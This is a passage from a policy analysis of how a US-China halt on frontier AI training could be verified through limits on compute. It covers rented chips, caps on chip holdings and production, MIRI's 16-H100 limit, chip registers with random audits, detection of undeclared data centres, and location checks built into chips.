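Lowering the threshold to 16 H100s would cover the small tenants, but operators would have to trace the ultimate owners of thousands of minor customers who pose no danger. Sixteen H100s usually fill two servers, and universities and start-ups rent that much all the time. Counting chip-hours would be easier. At 50% utilisation, an H100 does about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours and a run of 10^22 about 2,800. Operators already record chips and hours for billing, and they could report any customer whose total passed a set line. This method would not cover those who use their own chips, because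 they would have no billing records. A tenant could also stay below the line by dividing its work among several operators, so operators would have to pool their figures.

### What an announced halt might provoke

Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres well before the November rule. As Washington tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres built to sell computing to China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but companies that could apparently rent chips legally had less reason to smuggle them. The controls on owning chips had shifted a good part of the demand to renting.

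The AI Diffusion Rule is a closer example of what an announcement alone can do. The government published it in January 2025 but did not require compliance until mid-May. Within about two weeks of publication, the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients in the capped countries that the rule had started a race between importers for the available quota. The firm was advertising its services, and its comment does not show how many chips those clients rushed to order. Still, a buyer who expects a quota to run out has a reason to order early.

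If a halt counted chips by owner, parties would probably rush to lease them. Leasing would also be the quickest way to gain capacity before the halt began, because the chips are already running and the customer needs only a contract. If the terms protected existing contracts, a party could sign five-year leases during the negotiations and keep the capacity. Counting chips by user would remove that incentive, but it would encourage companies to have others train models for them, which is why the American rule covers intermediaries.

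The BIS rule took effect three days after its release, and shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, which left little time for a rush. Two governments could hardly move that fast during long negotiations, so leases, like chip orders, would need a cut-off date that falls before the talks become public.

A grace period like the one BIS gave existing tenants would also cause problems in a halt. A company already renting 10,000 H100s could do about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation, enough for 77 runs at the draft's ceiling. The parties could give operators 90 days to sort out their contracts but would have to stop the training on the first day.

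### Renting compared with owning

Rented chips add less to a tenant's lasting overhang than chips it owns, because the operator can close the account without an inspector entering the tenant's country. BIS can also threaten to cut off future American chips to foreign operators that serve restricted customers. If a halt broke down and American companies owned all 1.03 million rented chips in ChinaTalk's figure, Washington could have them withdrawn at once. The American lead, counted by who uses the chips, would then widen from just over five to one to almost nine to one. The overhang would not disappear, because the owners could use the same chips for American developers.

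For a single forbidden run, renting has advantages over owning. The chips are already installed, which saves the tenant about five months compared with taking chips out of storage. If a tenant started a 117-day run on 100,000 rented H100s and the operator noticed after 30 days, the operator could stop the run about a quarter of the way through. By then, the tenant would probably have downloaded a recent checkpoint and could continue on other chips. If the operator noticed only after the run ended, closing the account would not help because the tenant would already have the model.

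A growing number of leases is weaker evidence of a planned breakout than a growing stock at home, because a government that wanted to win a long race after the halt would not rely on chips its rival could switch off. A government that wanted a single stronger model might rely on them, especially if it could hide behind an intermediary. One standard for judging a breach is its effect on the rival, and by that standard leasing chips is usually less serious than stockpiling them at home if the operator monitors its tenants. Without monitoring, a cluster already installed in a friendly country gives hardly more warning than one at home.

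During a halt with working inspections, Washington might do better to let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres and have the operators report the chip-hours. The November rule makes sense when there is no halt, since Chinese companies can use rented chips to train better models now. But companies that lose their leases will look for other chips, including Huawei's Ascend and smuggled Nvidia hardware, which the United States can't monitor well or switch off. If inspections work, a million H100-equivalents in Malaysian data centres would worry Washington less than the same number in Chinese ones.

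China has no hold over American developers comparable to the one the United States has over Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because American developers mostly rent from American companies at home. A Chinese official who expected the halt to fail would also expect China to lose its rented capacity soon. China would therefore have a reason to replace leases with chips at home, even if it fully intended to comply. Plan A tries to even out this imbalance by placing each power's new data centres where its rival could overrun them. A less drastic version would put Chinese tenants in countries that neither power could easily pressure into closing their accounts. Malaysia and Singapore, which host much of this rented capacity, are poor candidates as long as their data centres run on American chips and need American licences to get more.

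## Caps on chip holdings

A halt agreement could set a holdings cap, a limit on the AI chips each party may own, install or control, however it gets them. Parties could buy chips until they reached the cap, and any purchase beyond it would be a breach, so neither side would have to guess the other's intentions. Negotiators would have to decide which chips to count. Some caps prevent an overhang but leave breakout time as short as before, while others lengthen breakout time but allow an overhang.

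### What a cap can limit

A cap on a party's total stock limits the overhang most directly. If neither side may own more computing power than it had when the halt began, each side's largest possible training run at the end will be about the same size as before, unless it moves more of its chips to one site or finds better training methods. But a freeze would not lengthen breakout time. If the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 formed one cluster, they could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten days, both before and after a five-year freeze. A cap would give the other side more warning only if it made owners give up chips they already had.

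A cap on yearly purchases works more slowly. The stock keeps growing until the number of chips that wear out each year equals the number of new ones, and it then settles at

long-run stock = yearly cap × average life of a chip

Buyers around the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If a cap held purchases at that level, the stock would settle at roughly 40 million if chips last three years and 80 million if they last six. To hold the stock at 20 million, roughly its level at the end of 2025, negotiators would have to cut purchases to 6.7 million a year if chips last three years, or 3.3 million if they last six. Analysts disagree about how long chips last, so negotiators could easily set the cap too high or too low by a factor of two.

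A cap on installed chips preserves the months of warning that installation takes, but it lets the overhang grow in storage.

A cap on chips outside monitored sites does not limit a country's total holdings. It is meant to make a secret training run so slow that nobody would attempt one. It would not slow a government that openly broke the halt in its declared data centres.

| What the cap limits | Overhang at the end of the halt | Breakout time |
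|---|---|---|
| Total stock | Fixed by the cap, apart from better algorithms | Longer only if owners must give up chips |
| Yearly purchases or production | Grows, then levels off within about one chip lifetime | Shrinks until the stock levels off |
| Installed chips | Grows with the chips in storage | Set by the installed chips for the first five months or so |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Not limited | Long for a secret run, unchanged for an open one |

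A treaty for a "global compute cap" can limit the compute used in training runs and require states to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, without limiting how many chips they own or buy.

### The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues caps only the chips outside monitored sites. No set of these chips may exceed 16 H100s in total speed or memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together on one job, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. The cap therefore allows two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building, but not three.

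Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to find every set of chips on its territory that exceeds the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could not split a cluster into smaller pieces to escape the rule. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips for this purpose under the Fifth Amendment if it compensated the owners.

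From then on, the draft's rules on 14 days' notice of transfers and supervised destruction would apply, and nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission.

The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving chips might require new data centre capacity, which could take a year or more to build. Until then, any chips without space would probably have to stay switched off. The draft's commentary also discusses a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would allow time to recruit more inspectors but also give governments more time to hide chips.

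The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. A higher limit would let unmonitored owners reach the banned range of training too quickly. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider slow enough when combined with a ban on research into better training methods. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which are worth about $500,000. Some universities would come under the rule, since MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

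Enforcement gets harder as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The draft's limit falls in that last range, and they expect that enforcing it would be a challenge. They still think the agreement might have to lower the limit to 8.

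The limit also covers the size of each cluster but not the number of small clusters a country may have. If ten clusters of 16 H100s worked together over the internet with no loss of efficiency, they would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days instead of two years. The draft forbids such a run, and its limits on memory and link speed are partly meant to make it difficult.

Better methods for training over slow connections weaken that protection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites work by Google DeepMind that trained models of about the same quality with a hundredth of the usual communication speed between chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists possible responses, including a stricter memory limit, a lower limit on cluster size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Barnett, who also worked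 on the MIRI draft, warns that a skilled adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

Unmonitored chips matter even if they are a tiny share of the total. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 escaped monitoring and one party gathered them into a cluster, those 200,000 chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 58 days.

### Deriving a limit from a target

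Negotiators could also start from how long they want an unmonitored run to take. The largest holding they could leave unmonitored is

number of chips = training ceiling ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × chosen time)

For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, H100s at 50% utilisation and a minimum time of one year, the result is

10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 32 chips

The draft's limit of 16 chips corresponds to a minimum time of two years. Raising the ceiling or shortening that time increases the allowed holding proportionally.

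| Training ceiling (FLOP) | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 128 H100s | 32 | 16 |
| 10^25 | 1,280 | 320 | 160 |
| 10^26 | 12,800 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10^27 | 128,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

A strict ceiling on training is therefore harder to verify than a loose one. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would only have to look for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which they could probably find, but with a ceiling of 10^24 they would have to look for a couple of servers in an office building. MIRI accepts that difficulty for the sake of caution. A government more worried about its rival's lead than about extinction might prefer a higher ceiling that inspectors could enforce with confidence.

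Any such limit becomes obsolete as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, the safe unmonitored holding falls from 32 chips to about 11 after one year, 4 after two and 1 after a little over three. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so after four or five years the limit would reach a single home computer. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at the highest rate the limit would fall below one H100 within the first year. Barnett expects controls based on computing power to become infeasible once a consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it wrong to try. A halt that lasts more than a few years therefore needs limits on research, or a ceiling high enough to leave room for several years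 of progress.

Someone would also have to lower the limit when needed. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the permitted cluster size at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore block every lasting reduction. If the agreement instead lowered the limit automatically every year unless both countries voted to keep it, one country's veto would leave the stricter limit in place.

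Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the thresholds. The panel would use a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models had needed. The proposal cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. But no panel would have the authority over Washington and Beijing that the Commission has over companies in the EU.

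The H100-equivalent stays useful longer than the limit, because a faster chip counts as more H100-equivalents. Still, computing speed alone doesn't determine what a cluster can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory speed and the links between chips also matter, but they consider these measures too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. Scher and colleagues' second limit, on memory, covers part of this gap.

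A lower limit would weaken only some parts of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still follow each new chip from the factory and block transfers to outsiders, however small the permitted cluster. But a lower limit would make theft in transit more attractive, because a thief would need fewer chips.

### Limits on production

A limit on production would keep chips from accumulating, so there would be fewer to find later. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips that makers have already sold. Scher and colleagues' draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. It also includes an optional yearly limit on output but does not specify a figure.

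Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the most developed quota scheme. Governments would agree on national quotas and divide them among their chipmakers, and a company would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. Inspectors would compare the chipmaker's records of each batch with the factory's output and shipments. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and existing stockpiles changed. Under a parallel system of export licences, individual buyers would also have quotas, and inspectors could penalise any buyer they found stockpiling excessively.

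One model for these caps is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects patients and researchers to need. A similar quota for chips would require an estimate of legitimate demand for inference, which is hard to check because each government would have a reason to overstate its own. The drug agency can also punish a company that lies to it, whereas the parties to a halt could only accuse each other.

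Any production limit would depend on countries outside the two powers. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of producers. An alliance of only these countries would restrict American companies' supply but not production at Huawei's factories. Taiwan's status also complicates a limit, because Beijing would object to treating it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

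A complete stop to production would be simpler to police than a quota, since any new AI chip would be a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep it as a last resort and think governments are unlikely to need it. Its effect on the existing stock would depend on how long the chips last. If they lasted three years, nearly all of them would be gone three years after production stopped. If they lasted six, more than 96% would still be working at that point, because most of them are recent purchases. A production stop meant to lengthen breakout time might therefore have almost no effect for several years.

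### The American country limits of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to capping national chip holdings. The United States wrote it without the agreement of the countries it limited, and later withdrew it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule was meant to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* saw the rule as an attempt to balance keeping advanced chips from reaching China through third countries with letting American companies build abroad, since demand for computing was growing too fast to serve from the United States alone.

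The rule was never enforced, so it provides no evidence of whether caps work, but its design is useful to anyone drafting one. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, each country's limit applied to its installed chips, measured in total processing performance, and shipments counted from 1 January 2025, about two weeks before publication. Because the start date had already passed, a country could not enlarge its allowance by importing quickly after the announcement. Importers within a country could still race one another for a share of it, as lawyers observed at the time.

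A halt would need the same precaution on a larger scale. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips so that they could keep unmonitored AI capabilities afterwards. If each side's cap equalled its holdings on the day of signature, every chip it bought during the talks would permanently raise its limit. As with orders and leases, the cap would have to be based on holdings at a date before the talks, and the two sides would have to agree on how many chips each had then.

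The rule also exempted many chips from its national limits. Certified companies from a list of favoured countries could install chips abroad without using up the host's allowance, and other certified companies had their own allowances. These exemptions suited a policy meant to spread American technology, but in a halt, a company-level allowance outside the national total would be an obvious way around the cap. BIS also declined to specify allocations for future years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. Two rivals would find it at least as hard to fix numbers far in advance.

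### The cost to people who use AI

A cap on total stock would restrict inference as well as training. If uses other than research and training took up three-quarters of the world's AI chips when the cap began and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would need almost twice the whole capped stock after one year and almost five times after two. Prices would rise, or providers would ration access. Demand might well grow more slowly without new models, and software updates can get more work out of existing chips, though the same updates would make those chips better at training.

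One reply is to exempt chips with slow links, which can serve users but cannot easily train models. Companies could then expand their services while the cap limited breakout. But the owner could replace the cables after leaving the agreement, and the DeepMind result suggests that slow links are becoming a weaker barrier to training. The exemption could thus create an uncounted overhang.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips instead of capping the total, which would avoid most of this drawback, but the overhang would keep growing unless the two powers agreed to limit production. That may be acceptable for a halt of a year or two. Over ten years, the stock would become so large that the halt's end or collapse would be much more dangerous than its beginning.

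### Equal caps and ratio caps

Any cap on total stock would raise the question of whether both powers get the same limit. If both were capped at what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, American cloud companies would have to give up about 93% of their chips and Chinese companies would give up none. An equal cap of 2 million H100-equivalents would require the American companies to give up 87% of theirs and let China's stock grow by more than 70%.

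Beijing could argue that equal caps are the only fair rule between sovereign states, and that a halt meant to prevent superintelligence need not preserve anyone's lead. MIRI's researchers might well accept this, since they think a lead gives no protection against an AI that nobody can control. Washington would reply that it was being asked to make nearly all the concessions. A government that, like Amodei, values the halt mainly as a chance to make AI safe while staying ahead would probably refuse to sign.

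The leader would give up much less under a ratio cap. Each side would keep its share, and any reductions would be by the same percentage. But a treaty would then make China's inferiority formal, as the naval ratios once did Japan's. The ratio would also depend on how chips were counted. If American cloud companies kept their 16 million H100-equivalents, China's allowance would be 1.16 million by Epoch AI's count of what Chinese companies own. It would be about 1.8 million if smuggled chips counted too, and 2.8 million if rented ones did as well. Congress would be unlikely to accept a larger legal allowance for China based on smuggled chips.

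Caps on purchases raise the same dispute, less visibly. If each power could add one million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted three years, each would own three million after three years, because all the older chips would have worn out. An equal purchase cap would erase the American lead within one chip lifetime. A rule that each side may only replace the chips it loses would preserve the lead indefinitely. A rule allowing both to expand by the same percentage would also preserve it, since 5% growth would give American cloud companies 800,000 extra chips in the first year and Chinese companies 58,000. Negotiators who described the production limit in Scher and colleagues' draft as "replacement plus a little growth" would have chosen a ratio without saying so.

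Equal purchase caps may still be the easiest compromise, because the leader would lose its advantage gradually and could see how well the halt was working before losing most of that advantage. A longer chip life would give the leader more time. The parties could also let the ratio between their stocks narrow only to an agreed figure. If they chose three to one and the American stock stayed at 16 million, the Chinese stock could rise to 5.3 million, which would take almost three years at the 1.5 million a year that Chinese factories might produce in 2028.

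The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft avoids the dispute because it is the same for every owner in every country and lets the leader keep its chips as long as inspectors can monitor them. That is an advantage in a negotiation, and it probably matters more than any technical argument for the number.

How low a cap can safely go depends on how many chips a party could hide. Suppose one power secretly keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents above the cap. If the cap is 1.16 million for each power, the cheat has about 9% more computing power than its rival. If the cap is 32,000, the level at which a run of 10^27 FLOP takes a year, the cheat has about four times as much and could finish that run in less than three months. A low cap gives both sides a long warning if they comply, but it also increases the advantage of a hidden stock. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million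 wide, about forty times the 32,000-chip cap. Until inspectors can narrow that range considerably, neither government could rely on a cap anywhere near that low.

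## Registers and inspections of chip holdings

A cap on chip holdings works only if each side believes the other's count. The usual proposal is a chip register, which lists the owner and location of each AI chip and is updated by the parties at every transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published plans for verifying AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations.

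*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that would be introduced in phases. Governments would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and set up a register. They would then add random audits and a chain of custody, a paper trail showing who is responsible for each chip. Next, makers would build security features into new chips. In the last phase, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not follow an international agency's safeguards. Belfield modelled the plan on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and expected the agency to consist of the United States and its allies, probably without China. A halt between the United States and China would need the same records but could not rely on the threat of refusing sales, because China makes its own chips.

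### How a register works

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would start the register by declaring every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days. Each entry would give the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected, which helps to show whether they could train a model together. Each party would then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

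Every chip also needs an identity that its owner cannot fake. Scher and Thiergart consider ordinary serial numbers too weak, since an owner could send a working chip to a secret site and put its number on a dead one. A stronger identity is a private key, a secret number locked inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip returns a signature that only its key can produce, and the inspector compares the signature with the register. Some chips, including the H100, already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a government with physical access. In 2024 they estimated that secure identities would take one to three years to develop.

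After the first declaration, the register is a matter of bookkeeping:

chips expected = last count + deliveries − transfers out − certified destructions

Suppose a country declares 1.2 million chips in January. During the year, chip owners there receive 300,000, send 50,000 abroad and destroy 40,000 under supervision. They should have 1.41 million in December, so if inspectors can find only 1.404 million, 6,000 are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium, but some of that material is always stuck in pipes or missed because of measurement error. Chips can be counted individually, so a gap means either a clerical mistake or missing chips.

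The number of chips delivered has to come from someone other than the owner. Inspectors would compare it with the sellers' records and the factories' output. Fewer than 20 factories made cutting-edge AI chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A factory could still report working chips as defective and divert them, which is another reason for the draft's rule that a chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

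The draft requires 14 days' notice of each transfer and lets inspectors watch the move. If the chips cross a border, the sender and recipient must also settle the route, custody and handover with the agreement's technical body. Under Belfield's chain of custody, the last recorded holder is responsible for a chip that disappears, so every company has a reason to check its customers.

Malaysia introduced a limited version of this duty in July 2025. Anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips from the country, or ships them through it, must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead and obtain a permit. The notice period is about twice the draft's, but the rule does not give Malaysia a running count of the chips in its data centres, because it covers only chips that leave or pass through the country.

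Inspectors then have to check the register against the actual chips. MIRI describes visits in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections at once, because they need only permission to enter, not new technology.

### What a random check can find

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. If a share *f* of the chips on the register is missing and inspectors check *n* entries at random, then

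chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The same number of checks works about as well for a register of five million chips as for one of 100,000. Belfield expects random audits to be enough because anyone diverting chips for a large training run would need a lot of them.

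The formula assumes that inspectors draw from the whole register and that the operator cannot fill a gap before they arrive. If inspectors chose three of ten sites and all the missing chips came from one site, they would have a 30% chance of visiting it. They would also need to see the chosen chips within hours, before a truck could bring substitutes.

Smaller gaps take far more checks to find. If 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors who make 300 checks will find a gap only about 26% of the time, and they would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. To have the same chance of noticing that 16 of five million registered chips were missing, they would have to check about 850,000, or one chip in six. Inspectors therefore have to rely mainly on cameras and seals between counts. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures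 quoted by Scher and colleagues.

Finding missing chips in a sample gives only a rough estimate of how many are missing overall. If three of 300 sampled chips were missing, the true share would probably lie between 0.2% and 2.9%, or 10,000 to 145,000 chips on a register of five million. The other side wouldn't know whether the cause was sloppy records or a breakout, and inspectors would have to follow up with a full count.

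### Small shares of a large stock

A random check tests only the entries on the list and can't find a chip that nobody declared. Suppose that factory and sales records show five million chips in a country and that, after all the checks, 2% remain unaccounted for. That is 100,000 chips. In one cluster at 50% utilisation, they would reach the draft's ceiling in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 10,100 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

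In a country with 50,000 chips, the same 2% would be 1,000 chips, and the run would take about 12 days. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the stock, so Scher and colleagues express their limit as a number of chips.

A growing stock therefore requires a more accurate register every year. If the stock of five million chips grew 2.5-fold in a year and the error stayed at 2%, the number of chips unaccounted for would rise from 100,000 to 250,000. To keep it at 100,000, the parties would have to cut the error to 0.8%. A cap on holdings would stop the tolerable error from shrinking, so it would help even if neither side feared an overhang.

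The 2.8 hours is the worst case, with all 100,000 chips in one place. That cluster would need about 100 megawatts and would be hard to hide, so an owner would more likely scatter the chips. But if they were split evenly among 100 buildings, the 1,000 chips in each could still reach the ceiling in about 12 days. A halt with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP could tolerate the same gap much more easily, because even the single cluster would need 117 days to reach it.

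### Chips sold before the register

Chips sold before anyone was keeping count are the hardest to register. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents and find that 15.7 million can be traced through public sources to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving something like a million chips without a known owner.

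Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, also built from public sources, covers sites with only about 15% of the stock. Governments could do much better, because they can compel companies to answer.

Scher and colleagues would start with the previous few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Domestic authorities would compare these records with owners' declarations and interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records. Governments could also pay owners to move their chips to monitored sites, buy broken chips, and run sting operations against dealers. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government project would probably have bought its chips through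 a traceable channel at some point.

A dishonest owner can claim that missing old chips failed and were scrapped years ago, because certified destruction begins only with the agreement. If a country had bought five million chips and explained away 3% of them this way, inspectors would have to accept or dispute the loss of 150,000 chips with little evidence either way.

The draft's 120-day deadline is also doubtful, because the appendix gives a slower schedule. Authorities would be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large sites, so the register would cover most of them early but miss the deadline for many of the small clusters.

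### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips under control, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They consider the first two technically feasible. However, controls on factories would weaken if dangerous training could be done with less sophisticated chips, which a small covert factory might be able to make. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

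The table combines the signs they describe with the judgments of Scher and colleagues about which sites inspectors could find.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Continuous power | What an outsider might notice | Chance of finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large buildings, substations, press reports | Very good | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Probably good | 28 hours |
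| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, and the site fits in a 12-metre container | Poor | 117 days |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 chips comes mainly from cooling. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States they are common on very large commercial buildings but appear on only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres stands out in a satellite image. Joshua Clymer, a researcher who built software to recognise data centres from above, found every site in his sample over 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Only four sites in the sample were that small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit is based on this one public analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect more than he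 did.

Their assessment of the other methods is similar:

| Method | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, sales records and informants | Trace most chips to an owner | Small sites employ few people and leave few records |
| Aircraft and drones | Show the outside of a building in more detail than satellites | A state can refuse overflight |
| Electricity records | Reveal a large, constant load | Crypto mines and smelters look alike, and the owner can generate its own power |
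| Network surveillance | Pick up faint signs of training | The owner can disconnect the cluster from outside networks |
| Vibration, noise and other ground sensors | Confirm a suspected site, even underground | Someone has to place them nearby, and damping can hide the signal |

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about electricity. They point out that a large site needs transmission lines, which satellites can see, and that burying the lines would be slow and also visible. Inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. This is convincing for 100,000 chips but much less so for a few thousand. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size.

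Deliberate concealment also raises the number of chips that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves and using the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Tracking misses chips that never entered the register. Satellites can find a large site even if nobody declared it, but they can't tell which data centres contain AI chips.

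Nuclear inspectors face the same division. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities, then investigate the suspect sites. These investigations are much more common in countries that have accepted an additional agreement that makes them politically easier to start. In a halt, the United States and China would each supply most of the tips about the other. The rules would have to prevent either country from vetoing an inspection, or the tips would go uninvestigated.

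### Location checks inside chips

A chip could also help to prove where it is. In the best-developed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than about 200 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, since a response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Belfield, who recommends the method, puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the check easier than he suggests. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it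 seem nearer.

Someone who extracted the chip's private key could defeat the location check by having a small device in Malaysia answer for the chip while it ran in China. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem, and in 2024 they thought location checks secure enough for an agreement between major powers were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected good solutions to take two to five years. But they think engineers could fit security hardware to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

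Location checks also say nothing about a chip with the power off. A stockpile in a warehouse would still need inspectors, seals or cameras.

American lawmakers want location checks for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require makers to add location verification to export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure version to take far longer. A rushed version might catch careless smugglers, but a government with good engineers could probably defeat it. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software for customers to monitor their chips. The software could also estimate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters, but a smuggler would not install it.

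China regards such features as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get into it, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing's suspicion would remain even if the two governments signed a halt, since a feature that reports a chip's location might also allow someone to shut the chip down. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese-designed device in an American data centre.

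Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a simple second processor beside each AI chip and enclosing both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers from both countries could examine the second processor more easily than an entire AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and installation another year. Scher and colleagues also mention an openly agreed kill switch in each side's clusters, which would allow either country to shut down the other's chips permanently. This arrangement would be symmetrical, but a government that feared hidden kill switches in 2025 would need a very strong reason to accept a declared one.

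### Secrecy, cost and hiding chips early

Companies and armed forces have good reasons to keep inspectors out of their data centres. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. To address this concern, Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Counting chips is also much less intrusive than checking how they are used, because an inspector can count them and check their keys without seeing any code or model weights.

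Military sites are harder to inspect. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities, although Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could look unfair. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI chips in such places. A register of locations would also be a list of targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk for far more sensitive weapons. Under the 1991 START I treaty, they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms.

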